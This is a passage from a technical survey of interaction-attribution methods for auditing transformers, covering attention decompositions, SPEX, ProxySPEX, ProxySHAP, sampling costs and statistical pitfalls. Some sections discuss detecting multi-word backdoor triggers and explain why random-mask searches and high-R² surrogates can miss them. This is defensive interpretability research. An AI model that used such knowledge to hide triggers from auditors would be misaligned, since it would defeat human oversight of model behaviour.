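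Relative attention also doesn't depend on the number of other tokens. A token with a score of 3 has a relative attention of 3 whether there are nine other tokens with a score of 0 or 999 of them, but its attention weight is 0.691 in the first case and 0.020 in the second. An auditor can therefore use relative attention to explain why a head attends more to one token than another, but not to establish that the head moved much information from that token.

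Franco and colleagues later abandoned relative attention in ACC++ because they found that it added spurious components to their traces. If a piece of the input adds $C_j$ to the score of each token $j$, ACC++ estimates its contribution to the weight of token $k$ as

$$\int_0^1 p_k(t)\Big(C_k - \sum_j p_j(t)\,C_j\Big)\,dt,$$

where $p_j(t)$ is the attention weight of token $j$ after multiplying all the scores by $t$. The formula compares what the piece adds to the chosen token's score with what it adds on average, and tokens with more attention count more in this average. A strong rival therefore has more influence than it does in relative attention.

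It is unclear how much of the reduction in trace size came from using the real softmax, because ACC++ also changed how it divides the input into pieces. Each contribution it computes is a single number that includes a share of every interaction, so the auditor still can't see which pieces depend on one another.

Another quantity helps when only the features on one key token are in question. The log odds of attending to that token are

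$$\ln\frac{a_k}{1-a_k} = s_k - \ln\sum_{j\ne k}e^{s_j}.$$

Unlike relative attention, the log odds determine the attention weight exactly. If the query and all the other tokens stay the same, the second term is constant and the key features again don't interact. But changing a query feature can change the scores of all the other tokens, and then interactions of three or more features reappear.

### Multiplying by values

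An attention weight affects the output only through what the head copies. If the weight were equal to the score, each contribution to the output would contain the activations of three features: a query feature, a key feature that attracts attention, and a feature that the head copies. In the "Aunt Sally" example, these could be a query for a relative's name, the key feature "name of an aunt or uncle" and the copied feature "Sally". If the contribution is 3 when all three are present and 0 when any is missing, it is entirely a three-way interaction. If the head copies the same feature that attracts attention, the interaction involves only two features.

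Attribution graphs hold the attention weights fixed, which makes the output additive in the copied features. Kamath and colleagues explain the weights separately. But the two explanations don't add up to the effect of removing a feature that affects both the attention weight and the copied amount. Suppose removing it lowers the weight from 0.9 to 0.3 and the copied amount from 2 to 1. The output falls from 1.8 to 0.3, a loss of 1.5. Changing only the weight would lower the output by 1.2, and changing only the copied amount would lower it by 0.9. These sum to 2.1, and the difference of 0.6 is the interaction between the two changes.

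Chen and colleagues face the same issue when they trace credit for an answer back through a model. An earlier component can influence a head through its queries, keys or values, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-, K- and V-composition. Some versions of the method follow only the keys, while others give each route a third of the credit. The equal split is a convention, since a product of three factors is zero if any one of them is zero. On the Mary and John task, the method gave the correct name more credit than any other token in 97% of prompts for GPT-2 Small. This supports the totals for each token but doesn't show that the split between the routes is right.

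### How the degree grows with depth

Henry, Marchetti and Kohn (2024) study attention without the softmax in *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention*. The output of one layer is then a polynomial of degree 3 in its inputs, meaning each term multiplies three inputs. *Do Neural Models Prefer Their Submodels?* (2026) uses the same cubic form. The next layer's queries, keys and values each have degree 3, so its scores have degree 6 and its outputs degree 9.

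| Layer | Degree of the score | Degree of the output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 18 | 27 |
| $l$ | $2\times 3^{l-1}$ | $3^l$ |

These networks have no residual connections, but in a real transformer the input to one layer can also pass unchanged to the next, so the figures are upper limits. In the "Aunt Sally" example without the softmax, an earlier head could write the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature by multiplying three features: "first name" on the query side, "title before a name" on the key side and the copied "Aunt". The later head multiplies this by one feature of the second "Aunt", which gives a degree of 4. The degree would reach the limit of 6 only if attention in the earlier layer had also produced that feature of the second "Aunt".

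The degree sets the maximum order of the interactions, and the order is lower when a feature appears more than once in a product. Even so, 100 features form about 1.9 trillion candidate groups of nine. The products also span more tokens as depth increases. In the formula that Henry and colleagues derive, each term in a token's output involves a choice of one source token after one layer, four after two layers and 13 after three. In a text of 100 tokens, there are 100 million ways to choose four if order matters and tokens can repeat.

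Restoring the softmax removes even these limits, and so do most MLPs, whose activation functions are not polynomials.

### Which higher orders an auditor can avoid

The highest possible interaction order depends on the quantity and the features an auditor chooses. The first four rows of this table use features at the head's own input and hold the normalisation divisor fixed.

| Quantity to explain | Highest order |
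| --- | --- |
| Attention score, log ratio or relative attention | 2 |
| Head's output, with attention weights fixed | 1 |
| Attention weight | No general limit |
| Head's output, with attention weights free to change | No general limit |
| Later score or final answer, from features in an early layer | No general limit |

If every layer has its own dictionary, each attention score again involves interactions of at most two features. But some higher-order interactions then become part of the features themselves. Suppose a model misbehaves only when three particular words appear together, and an early layer combines them into one "trigger present" feature. A later head might attend because of a single pair that includes this feature. The list of query-key terms would be correct and short, but it wouldn't reveal the three words.

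Asking what activates a feature is a three-way question about the input. The auditor also has to examine higher-order interactions to learn whether an attention weight is large enough to matter, or whether disabling several features together would change the answer. No log ratio inside one head can answer these questions, so the auditor has to use masked runs and search for the groups that matter.

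## Searching for higher-order interactions with a limited number of runs

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, or 1,024 in total. If an auditor treats each head as a part to keep or remove, there are 523,776 pairs, 178,433,024 triples and about 45.5 billion sets of four. At one run per second, measuring the Möbius coefficients of all the triples would take more than five and a half years. The auditor therefore needs a practical way to find the important groups without testing every candidate.

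### Why enumeration stops at about 20 parts

With a maximum order of three, Faith-Shap has to fit 1,351 values for 20 parts, including the constant, and about 179 million for 1,024 parts. An ordinary regression needs at least as many masks as values. The LASSO, a regression with a penalty that pushes most values to zero, can use fewer masks, but it still needs a column for every group, so 43,000 masks would produce a table with 7.7 trillion entries.

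SHAP-IQ, another estimator, avoids the regression. It computes a differently weighted average of the same masked outputs for each group, so it can use fewer masks than there are groups. It still has to compute one average per group, and Thies and colleagues found these averages inaccurate.

Kang and colleagues put the practical limit of such methods at about 20 parts. In their own tests, the limit was lower for higher orders. They could run Faith-Banzhaf, a version of Faith-Shap that gives all masks equal weight, up to order four on texts of at most 15 words, order three on 31 words and order two on 63. Shapley-Taylor didn't finish within thirty minutes on either of their question-answering datasets.

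### SPEX: mixing groups and then separating them

SPEX, published in February 2025, replaces the model with a surrogate that has only a few Fourier coefficients:

$$G(T) = \sum_{S\in\mathcal K} (-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,\hat F(S).$$

The task is to find the short list of groups $\mathcal K$. SPEX assumes that few coefficients are large (sparsity) and that the large ones belong to small groups (low degree).

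SPEX first gives each part a random label of eight binary digits. It then assigns each group of parts to one of 256 bins by combining the members' labels with XOR, digit by digit. Next, it runs the model on 256 masks, one for each string of eight digits. A mask keeps a part if its label and the string share a 1 in an odd number of places. A Fourier transform of the 256 outputs gives one number per bin, the sum of the coefficients of all groups in that bin. Engineers call this mixing of coefficients "aliasing".

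An example with two-digit labels is small enough to check by hand. Let the labels be 01 for A, 10 for B, 11 for C and 01 for D. The four masks keep the sets {}, {A, C, D}, {B, C} and {A, B, D}. The pair {A, B} goes into bin 11 because 01 and 10 combine to 11. The groups {C}, {B, D} and {A, C, D} also go into bin 11. If only {A, B} has a large coefficient among these four groups, the bin's value is close to that coefficient.

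To find out which group the value came from, SPEX repeats the runs with some parts flipped, so that every mask that kept those parts now removes them, and vice versa. This changes the sign of a group's coefficient if an odd number of its members are flipped. In the example, flipping A changes the sign of bin 11 and flipping C does not, so the group contains A but not C.

Flipping one part at a time would take 1,024 rounds. If every group had only one member, ten rounds would be enough. We could number the parts in binary and, in each round, flip all the parts whose numbers have a 1 in a given digit. The ten signs would give the binary digits of the part's number. For larger groups, SPEX takes the sets of parts to flip from a BCH code, an error-correcting code from digital communications. With about $5\log_2 n$ sets, every group of up to five parts produces a different pattern of signs, and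 a standard decoding algorithm recovers the group from the pattern.

Smaller coefficients in the same bin act as noise and can reverse some signs. Decoding is guaranteed to work if the size of the group plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. The guarantee therefore covers a pair with up to three wrong signs, but covers a group of five only if every sign is correct. SPEX also tries alternatives for the least certain signs, which lets it decode some of the remaining cases.

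Decoding usually fails when two large coefficients share a bin. SPEX therefore uses three independent sets of labels, so groups that share a bin under one set will probably fall in different bins under another. Once SPEX has decoded a group, it subtracts the group's coefficient from all three of its bins. This can leave a single large coefficient in a bin that had two. SPEX repeats the process until it finds no new groups.

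With 80 large coefficients, each has a 73% chance of being alone in its bin under one set of labels, and about a 2% chance of sharing a bin under all three sets. With 1,000 large coefficients, the chance of being alone falls to 2%, so the subtraction has few bins to start from.

The number of masks is approximately

$$3 \times 256 \times 5 \times \log_2 n,$$

for three sets of labels, 256 bins and $5\log_2 n$ shifts. For 1,024 parts this is 38,400. The actual number is 43,008, because the code for this size has 55 shifts and each set of labels also needs an unshifted round, which gives $3\times256\times56$. By the formula, doubling the number of parts adds just 3,840 masks, although the number of groups of five grows about 32-fold. With 14 parts or fewer, running every possible mask is cheaper.

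### How well SPEX predicts masked outputs

Kang and colleagues tested the surrogates on 10,000 new random masks per input and reported $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's output that the surrogate predicts. The parts were words in film reviews, sentences in HotpotQA (questions that require combining several articles) and words in DROP (questions that require counting or arithmetic). The comparison included LIME, SHAP and Banzhaf values, which score only single parts.

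| Input | SPEX | Best enumerating method | Best single-part method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | Not feasible | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | Not feasible | 0.53 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
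| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | Not feasible | 0.48 |

SPEX does about as well as enumeration where enumeration is feasible, and unlike enumeration it still works on long inputs. For the longest reviews, its surrogates averaged only 82 coefficients, fewer than the number of words. But they left 29% of the variation unexplained on those reviews and 45% on the longest DROP passages.

The test masks remove about half of the input, as do the masks used to fit SPEX. SHAP scores −17.31 on the longest reviews, partly because Shapley values give much more weight to nearly empty and nearly full inputs. Because the table compares predictions for half-deleted texts, an auditor who cares about small changes to an intact prompt needs a different test.

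HotpotQA also has human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question. SPEX recovered more of these sentences than Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap did at order three. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found was between the three labelled sentences.

In another case, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini incorrectly answered a variant of the trolley problem 92.1% of the time. In this variant, the trolley is heading away from the people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. SPEX found a strong four-way interaction among the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing "trolley" alone with synonyms made little difference, but replacing all four words reduced the failure rate to nearly zero. This confirms that the four words matter together.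 To show that "trolley" is necessary, the researchers would also have to replace only "pulling" and "lever", but they do not report that result.

### ProxySPEX: fitting boosted trees

ProxySPEX, also from 2025, adds a third assumption, called hierarchy, that when a large group has a strong interaction, some of its smaller subsets usually do too. Its surrogate is a set of gradient-boosted trees. Each tree sorts the masks by yes-or-no tests, such as whether the mask keeps word 12, and assigns a number to each endpoint, or leaf. The surrogate's prediction for a mask is the sum of the numbers at the leaves it reaches across all trees. Training fits each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones.

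ProxySPEX first runs the model on random masks and fits the trees to the outputs. It then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly, working from the leaves to the root. Suppose a branch point tests part $i$, and the branches for "removed" and "kept" have coefficients $v_0(S)$ and $v_1(S)$ for a group $S$ that does not contain $i$. The combined coefficients are

$$\hat G(S)=\frac{v_0(S)+v_1(S)}{2},\qquad \hat G(S\cup\{i\})=\frac{v_0(S)-v_1(S)}{2}.$$

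For example, a tree might output 1 only if the mask keeps both A and B. The branch point for B has the values 0 and 1, which gives a constant of 1/2 and a coefficient of −1/2 for B. Combining these with the zero from A's other branch gives a constant of 1/4 and coefficients of −1/4 for A, −1/4 for B and 1/4 for the pair. ProxySPEX keeps the largest coefficients, usually about 200, and can refit them to the original outputs.

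The evidence for hierarchy comes from 20 samples of a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. Butler and colleagues ran SPEX until its $R^2$ exceeded 0.9 and listed the groups with the largest coefficients. For each group, they calculated what share of the subsets formed by removing one part were also on the list. This share averaged above 80% for every list length.

Single parts can inflate this average. The only such subset of a single part is the empty set, so every single part scores 100% if the constant is on the list. A list with the constant, 59 single parts and 40 pairs averages 80% even if each pair has only one of its members on the list. A stricter measure counts the groups whose subsets are all on the list. It fell somewhat as the lists grew, but Butler and colleagues still consider it strong support for hierarchy. The two models tested were DistilBERT, a small text classifier,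 and CLIP, which matches images to text, so the evidence doesn't cover large generative models.

On these two tasks, ProxySPEX matched the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. The speedup was smaller, about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for CLIP, because fitting the trees also takes time. Across four datasets, including HotpotQA and DROP, ProxySPEX's surrogates were about 15–25% more accurate than a LASSO fitted to single parts. Removing the words or patches ProxySPEX selected also changed the output more.

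The tests used between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ masks. For 1,024 parts, that would be 20,480 to 81,920 masks, and the upper end is more than SPEX needs. Butler and colleagues chose this budget because they assumed that the number of important interactions grows with the number of parts, whereas SPEX's standard setting allows for the same number at any length. The tenfold saving was therefore shown only for inputs of up to about 500 parts and may not hold for larger ones.

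### ProxySHAP: exact values from trees, plus a correction

ProxySHAP, published by Thies and colleagues in May 2026, also fits boosted trees to masked outputs but skips the Fourier coefficients. Because interaction indices are linear, the model's interaction splits into two pieces,

$$\phi_S(F) = \phi_S(G) + \phi_S(F-G),$$

where $G$ is the tree surrogate. ProxySHAP calculates the first piece exactly. It can estimate the second from the errors that the trees make on the masks already collected.

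The exact calculation goes through the leaves one by one. A mask reaches a leaf if it keeps certain parts and removes certain others. Suppose a leaf with value 8 requires A and B to be present and C to be absent. When C is absent, the discrete derivative for A and B is 8, and when C is present it is 0, so the leaf adds 4 to their Banzhaf interaction. It adds −4 for A and C, −8 for all three, and nothing for any group that includes a part outside the path.

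This last property makes a search among thousands of parts feasible. The default surrogate has 100 trees with at most six questions on each path, so each tree has at most 64 leaves. Each leaf involves at most 20 triples. The surrogate therefore has at most 128,000 non-zero triples, compared with 178 million candidates among 1,024 heads. However, it can't represent interactions of more than six parts.

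The correction usually gives every group a non-zero value, so the result is no longer a short list. It can also add more noise than it removes because of its variance. Thies and colleagues recommend it for fewer than 30 parts, or when the number of masks is far above $n^{k-1}$ for interactions up to order $k$. For triples among 1,024 heads, that would require far more than a million masks.

A test on 54 datasets compared ProxySHAP with ProxySPEX, SHAP-IQ, two sampling methods and KernelSHAP-IQ, which fits interactions by weighted regression. It measured each method's squared error relative to exact or independently computed interactions, which is a more direct test than predicting masked outputs. ProxySHAP generally had the lowest error, often by orders of magnitude, but KernelSHAP-IQ sometimes did better for pairs among roughly 30 parts when it had many masks. All the tree-based methods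 used the same default trees, although ProxySPEX normally tunes its own.

The 54 datasets give little evidence about language models, because 46 are tables whose parts are columns and only one is text, with 14 parts per input. In 24 of the tables, including every dataset with more than 35 parts, the model being explained also uses boosted trees. The results for more than 1,000 parts therefore show that trees can imitate other trees. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this bias and point to other kinds of model where ProxySHAP keeps its advantage. Of these, CLIP is the closest to a language model, with about 60–72 image patches and words. ProxySHAP explained CLIP better than ProxySPEX and an earlier regression method did, but the correction did not help.

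### Other surrogates

A tensor network represents the $2^n$ numbers of a set function as a chain or tree of much smaller tables. Heidari and colleagues fit a tensor network as a surrogate for the model, then compute interactions from it without listing masks. They replace the on-off switches of the parts outside a group with a single variable $t$ between 0 and 1, so the group's discrete derivative becomes a polynomial in $t$. Evaluating this polynomial at a few values of $t$ recovers the derivative's total over contexts of each size, and the Shapley interaction index can be computed from these totals. An interaction of order $k$ takes $2^k(n-k+1)$ evaluations of the surrogate and none of the original model.

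The calculation is exact for the surrogate, but the surrogate may not match the model. On a diabetes dataset with ten features, the cosine similarity between the surrogate's values and the model's exact values was 0.99 for single features, 0.64 for pairs and only 0.14 for triples. KernelSHAP-IQ was little better on triples, at 0.18 with 1,000 runs. Heidari and colleagues report speedups of 25 to 1,000 times, but these exclude the time spent fitting the surrogate. Including it reduces the speedup for triples on the diabetes data to between 2.5 and 10 times.

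Pretrained models can also serve as surrogates. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance to make predictions from small tables. On artificial functions with a few Fourier coefficients of order three or less, TabPFN captured the interactions better than the baseline methods, including when data were scarce or noisy.

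### Where the assumptions fail

Several studies suggest that interactions are sparse. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) ranked interactions from many inputs by strength and found that few were strong. *Spectral Feedback for Test-Time Alignment of Protein Diffusion Models* (2026) ran SPEX with a budget of 100,000 on protein models and found that a few coefficients, mostly of low order, predicted the outputs well. However, the search only covered interactions up to order five.

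Whether a function is sparse also depends on which coefficients we count. This table compares a conjunction with two other simple rules. Removed parts have the value 0.

| Rule | Möbius coefficients | Fourier coefficients | Smaller subsets also visible? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conjunction of $k$ parts | 1 | $2^k$, each of size $2^{-k}$ | Yes, all equally |
| Parity of $k$ parts | $2^k-1$ | 2, including the constant | No |
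| Counting ten copies of a word | 1,023 | Singles and pairs explain 92% of the variation | Yes |

The last row is for the head that counts a repeated word. Although this head has many Möbius coefficients, a Fourier surrogate with 55 coefficients and a constant describes it well.

Boosted trees fail on parity, the opposite case, because it has no lower-order effects. If the output is the parity of A, B and C, its average is 1/2 whether a mask keeps A or removes it. Splitting the masks by A therefore gains nothing, nor does splitting them further by B. Only the third split helps, so a tree that picks the best split at each step has no basis for choosing the first one. SPEX can decode the same triple easily because the triple has one large coefficient and fewer than six parts. Butler and colleagues confirmed the weakness of boosted trees, which did badly on artificial functions made of ten random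 groups of five parts, where no group had interactions among its subsets.

A conjunction fully satisfies the hierarchy assumption, but its Fourier coefficients shrink as it gains parts. With ten parts, it has 1,024 coefficients of about 0.001 each, which is too many for 256 bins, and most are too small to distinguish from noise. Converting to Möbius coefficients doesn't solve this, because the conversion multiplies the top coefficient by $2^{10}$ and turns an error of 0.001 into an error of about 1. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm, which searches for Möbius coefficients directly, fails in practice for the same reason.

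A more basic problem is that random masks rarely leave a large conjunction intact. If each mask keeps every part with probability 1/2, all $k$ parts survive in one mask out of $2^k$ on average. To have a 95% chance of seeing the conjunction at least once, an auditor needs

$$N = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-2^{-k})}$$

masks. This is 23 masks for three parts, 95 for five, about 3,070 for ten and 3.1 million for twenty.

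Seeing an interaction once doesn't identify its parts, because the mask that keeps them also keeps about half of the other parts. With 1,024 parts, it takes about ten masks that keep the whole interaction before only one irrelevant part is expected to be present in all of them. Since only about one mask in 1,000 keeps the whole interaction, the search needs about 10,000 masks, even if the output has no noise.

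A surrogate can have a high $R^2$ and still miss a higher-order interaction. A ten-part trigger that changes the output from 0 to 1 adds only about 0.001 to the variance over random masks. If the rest of the prompt produces a variance of 0.1, missing the trigger lowers the surrogate's $R^2$ by only about 0.01.

Choosing the masks differently makes the search much easier. ProxySHAP chooses the number of parts to keep uniformly at random, so masks that keep nearly every part are common. A conjunction of $k$ parts then survives in one mask out of $k+1$ on average. For ten parts that is one in eleven, so 32 masks give a 95% chance of seeing the conjunction at least once.

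If the full prompt causes the bad behaviour, the auditor can remove one part at a time. With 1,024 parts, 1,025 runs identify all ten members of the conjunction, because removing any of them stops the behaviour. This fails if the prompt contains the trigger twice, since either copy is enough. Using larger parts can also help. If the parts are sentences, a ten-word trigger spread over two sentences becomes a pair, and a quarter of random masks keep both.

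Masks only remove parts, so none of these searches can reveal a trigger that is missing from the prompt.

### What the experiments removed

Most of the language-model tests mask words or sentences, and the vision tests mask image patches. Other experiments remove table columns, atoms in molecules or training images. For the last of these, Butler and colleagues reused the results of 300,000 retrained image classifiers. They also applied ProxySPEX to whole attention heads, which is the closest any of this work comes to the inside of attention.

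None of these papers searches for interactions among query-key features. The feature products in *PolySAE* help rebuild an activation vector and do not measure an effect on attention. As future work, Kang and colleagues suggest combining SPEX with a model's internal structure, and Heidari and colleagues mention mechanistic interpretability.

Such a search could take little compute for a single head's attention weight. Once an auditor has listed the query-key terms and fixed the normalisation, removing a feature only deletes its terms from the scores, so the auditor can recompute the softmax instead of running the model. With 100 active features on the query token and 100 on one key token, SPEX would use 31,488 masks for the 200 features. Each mask would require adding up at most 10,000 stored terms, for a total of at most about 315 million additions, which an ordinary computer could easily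 do.

The number of runs is limited again when the output is the model's final answer, because each mask then requires running all the later layers. The assumptions of sparsity and hierarchy would also need to be tested on features. Finding that they hold for the words of a film review is not evidence that they hold for features, which overlap and depend on the dictionary.

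## How many samples a reliable estimate needs

If an auditor fixes the prompt, the mask and the baseline, rerunning the model gives the same output, apart from small rounding differences. A pair's Möbius coefficient on one prompt then takes four runs and has no sampling error. Sampling error arises when the baseline is drawn at random, when an index averages over more contexts than the auditor can run, or when the conclusion has to hold for untested prompts.

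### The basic cost

An interaction of order $k$ adds and subtracts $2^k$ outputs. Subtracting two noisy numbers doesn't cancel independent noise, because the variances add. If each output has independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the interaction has variance $2^k\sigma^2$. Measuring each output $R$ times divides this by $R$, so reaching a standard error $\varepsilon$ takes

$$N = 2^k R = \frac{4^k\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

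runs in total. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.025$:

| Order | Outputs combined | Repeats of each | Total runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 | 64 | 256 |
| 3 | 8 | 128 | 1,024 |
| 5 | 32 | 512 | 16,384 |

Each extra order quadruples the cost, and so does halving the standard error. These figures are for one group of parts in one context.

### When one set of masks serves every group

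A broad search can reuse the same masks for every group, as SHAP-IQ does with its weighted averages. ProxySHAP's optional correction takes the same kind of average over the errors of its fitted trees. Thies and colleagues prove how the variance of such an average grows for the Shapley interaction index. They assume that the masks are independent and that every number of kept parts is equally likely. For $m$ masks, $n$ parts and outputs no larger than $M$ in magnitude, the variance is at most a constant times

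$$\frac{M^2\log n}{m}\ \text{ for single parts}, \qquad \frac{M^2\,n^{k-1}}{m}\ \text{ for order } k\ge 2.$$

The growth comes from a few rare masks with very large weights. For one pair among 1,024 heads, the mask that keeps everything except that pair turns up about once in 537 million draws, but its output gets a weight of about 525,000. Most samples miss this mask, and a sample that includes it gives a very different estimate.

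The proof also gives the constants. If the output is 1 for every mask, the true interactions are zero, but the estimate has a variance of about $2{,}080/m$ for a pair and $532{,}000/m$ for a triple. A standard error of 0.025 would take 3.3 million masks for pairs and 850 million for triples. No better general bound exists for this estimator, because its variance in this example grows as fast as the theorem allows.

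Trees that fit well leave only small errors to average. If no error exceeds 0.1, the worst-case variance falls by a factor of 100. With 43,008 masks, SPEX's budget for 1,024 parts, the standard error would then be at most 0.022 for pairs but could reach 0.35 for triples. These figures are only a guide, because the theorem assumes a function chosen independently of the masks, while ProxySHAP fits the trees and estimates their errors on the same masks.

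Because of this growth, Thies and colleagues recommend the correction only when there are few parts or very many masks. On 32 tabular datasets, the correction made pair estimates more accurate as the number of masks grew, but it helped less when there were more parts. For medium-sized problems, it helped only above 10,000 masks. For higher-order interactions, it could make estimates worse even with many masks.

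Banzhaf interactions need far fewer samples. If a coin toss decides whether to keep each part, every output gets a weight of $+2^k$ or $-2^k$ for a group of $k$ parts. With $m$ masks and outputs of magnitude at most $M$, the variance of the estimate is at most $4^kM^2/m$, however many parts the model has. When $M = 1$, a standard error of 0.025 takes at most 25,600 masks for pairs and 102,400 for triples, and the same masks can be used for every group. The drawback is that these averages include almost no contexts close to the intact model.

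### Measuring four outputs together

A pair's four outputs can share much of their noise. If all four runs use the same random replacement and it raises each output by 0.3, adding two outputs and subtracting the other two cancels the increase. For each random context, Aghilar and colleagues run the masks with neither part, each part alone and both parts, using identical replacement values. They call this diamond sampling, after the shape the four masks form in a diagram.

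Write $F_0$, $F_i$, $F_j$ and $F_{ij}$ for the four outputs. Coupling them lowers the variance if

$$\mathrm{Cov}(F_{ij},F_i)+\mathrm{Cov}(F_{ij},F_j)+\mathrm{Cov}(F_i,F_0)+\mathrm{Cov}(F_j,F_0) > \mathrm{Cov}(F_{ij},F_0)+\mathrm{Cov}(F_i,F_j).$$

The left side covers masks that differ in one part, and the right side covers masks that differ in both. The variance falls by twice the difference between the two sides. Suppose each output has a variance of 0.01, and the correlation is 0.9 between masks that differ in one part and 0.85 between masks that differ in both. The left side is then 0.036 and the right side is 0.017, so the variance falls from 0.04 to 0.002, and the pair that needed 256 runs needs about 13.

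The condition fails on the three-way XOR, where coupling raised the variance by about 16%. It held for all 45 pairs among ten attention heads in GPT-2 Small, where the median variance was 886 times lower with coupling. That figure overstates the practical benefit, because the alternative measured each of the four outputs in an unrelated context, which few researchers would do.

Each set of four masks gives information about only one pair of heads. At 13 runs per pair, measuring every pair among 1,024 heads would take 6.8 million runs, so it makes sense to find a shortlist of pairs with shared random masks and then measure those pairs with coupled masks.

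### False discoveries

Suppose that none of the 523,776 pairs among 1,024 heads interacts. Testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce about 26,000 false alarms. If the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard error of 0.025, the largest estimate would typically be about 0.12, which would look convincing by itself.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so that the chance of even one false alarm stays below 5%. Each pair's estimate then has to lie about 5.3 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. An effect that only just passed the old threshold needs 7.4 times as many runs to pass the new one. Searching all 178 million triples raises the threshold only to 6.3, so the correction adds far fewer runs than the extra noise in a triple's estimate does.

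The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported interactions to a chosen level $q$. The auditor sorts the $M$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $r$ for which $p_{(r)} \le rq/M$, and reports the first $r$ pairs. With $q = 5\%$ and 1,000 reported pairs, about 50 or fewer should be false. The guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively related, but tests based on shared masks may be neither. A version that is valid under any dependence divides $q$ by about 14 for the number of pairs tested here.

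Both methods need a sensible null hypothesis. Few interactions in a trained network are exactly zero, because normalisation and the softmax connect almost everything. With enough runs, nearly every pair would therefore differ significantly from zero. It is more useful to test whether the interaction is larger than a size that would matter for the audit.

A simpler safeguard is for the auditor to search on one set of prompts, pick perhaps 50 pairs, and measure only those pairs on held-out prompts. With only 50 tests, the Bonferroni threshold drops to 3.3 standard errors. The new estimates also avoid the selection effect that inflated the old ones. Fresh masks on the old prompts wouldn't be enough, because a pair may interact strongly only through some peculiarity of those prompts.

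Selection also affects the unique, redundant and synergistic parts, because they depend on the largest and smallest gains over many contexts. Noise makes the largest gain look too large and the smallest too small. To keep the errors of all masks below $\epsilon$ at once, with probability $1-\alpha$, Aghilar and colleagues show that

$$K \ge \frac{B^2}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2V}{\alpha}$$

random replacements per mask are enough, where $V$ is the number of masks and $B$ is the range of the loss. With ten parts, a range of 1, an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence, this is 2,124 replacements for each of the 1,024 masks, or about 2.2 million runs. The redundant and synergistic parts could still be off by 0.2, because the errors of several masks add up.

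Statistics can't catch every false discovery. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) mentions "dead salmon" artefacts, named after a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead fish when it didn't correct for multiple tests. One control is to repeat the whole analysis on a model with random weights. Even autoencoders trained on such a model can produce features with plausible descriptions (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*).

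### Variation between prompts

More masks give a more precise answer for the prompts tested, but they don't show whether the answer holds for others. If an interaction varies between prompts with standard deviation $\tau$, and each prompt's estimate has its own standard error $e$, the average over $P$ prompts has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2+e^2}{P}}.$$

With $\tau = 0.2$ and the earlier noise of 0.1 per output, 256 runs on each of 20 prompts give a standard error of 0.045. The same total of 5,120 runs, split into 16 on each of 320 prompts, gives 0.0125.

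The best evidence on $\tau$ comes from circuit discovery, which looks for the connections between components that matter for a task. Researchers replace the signal on one connection with its value from an altered prompt, record how much the answer changes, and average the change over many prompts. The connections with the largest effects form the circuit. Interactions are unlikely to vary less than these single-connection effects, because they combine more measurements.

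Méloux and colleagues calculated these effects exactly for GPT-2 Small. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean, so an average with a relative standard error of 5% takes about 100 prompts. With a fast gradient-based approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the same precision takes more than 400 prompts.

They then sampled the original prompts with replacement to make 100 new datasets, and repeated the whole search on each, for three tasks and three models. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections both contain divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap was 0.561, which means two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. The results varied more in the two versions of Llama-3.2-1B than in GPT-2 Small, which is a bad sign for audits of much larger models.

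Different circuits can predict the full model's behavior about equally well, so accurate predictions don't show which circuit is right. On one task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, two settings of the method gave circuits of 28 and 10 connections that had only three in common. The larger circuit disagreed with the full model on 19% of prompts and the smaller one on 20%.

Some of this instability comes from the scoring method. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) improves a standard method that averages gradients over small steps from the altered prompt to the original. The new version gives more weight to steps where the connection's signal changes more. Circuits found from different samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped at least as much with this version as with the standard method.

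Wording is a harder problem because collecting more prompts doesn't remove its effect. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts about subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, and the prompt templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups, so an average over both may not describe either group well.

Méloux and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.799 between circuits when they paraphrased the prompts, which seems to contradict this. But they left subject–verb agreement out of that test and compared circuits averaged over whole datasets. If each dataset contains a similar mix of templates, the average can be stable even though individual prompts use different circuits. An auditor should therefore compare the results for each template before combining them.

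Wu and colleagues also show that ratios can exaggerate variation. They measured a circuit's error as the difference between its effect and the full model's, divided by the full model's effect. On one prompt, this error was 0.267 with 31 connections and rose to about 80 with a larger circuit. Such extreme values usually occurred when the full model's effect was close to zero. An interaction expressed as a percentage of a total effect can also become very large when that total is close to zero.

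### Variation between baselines

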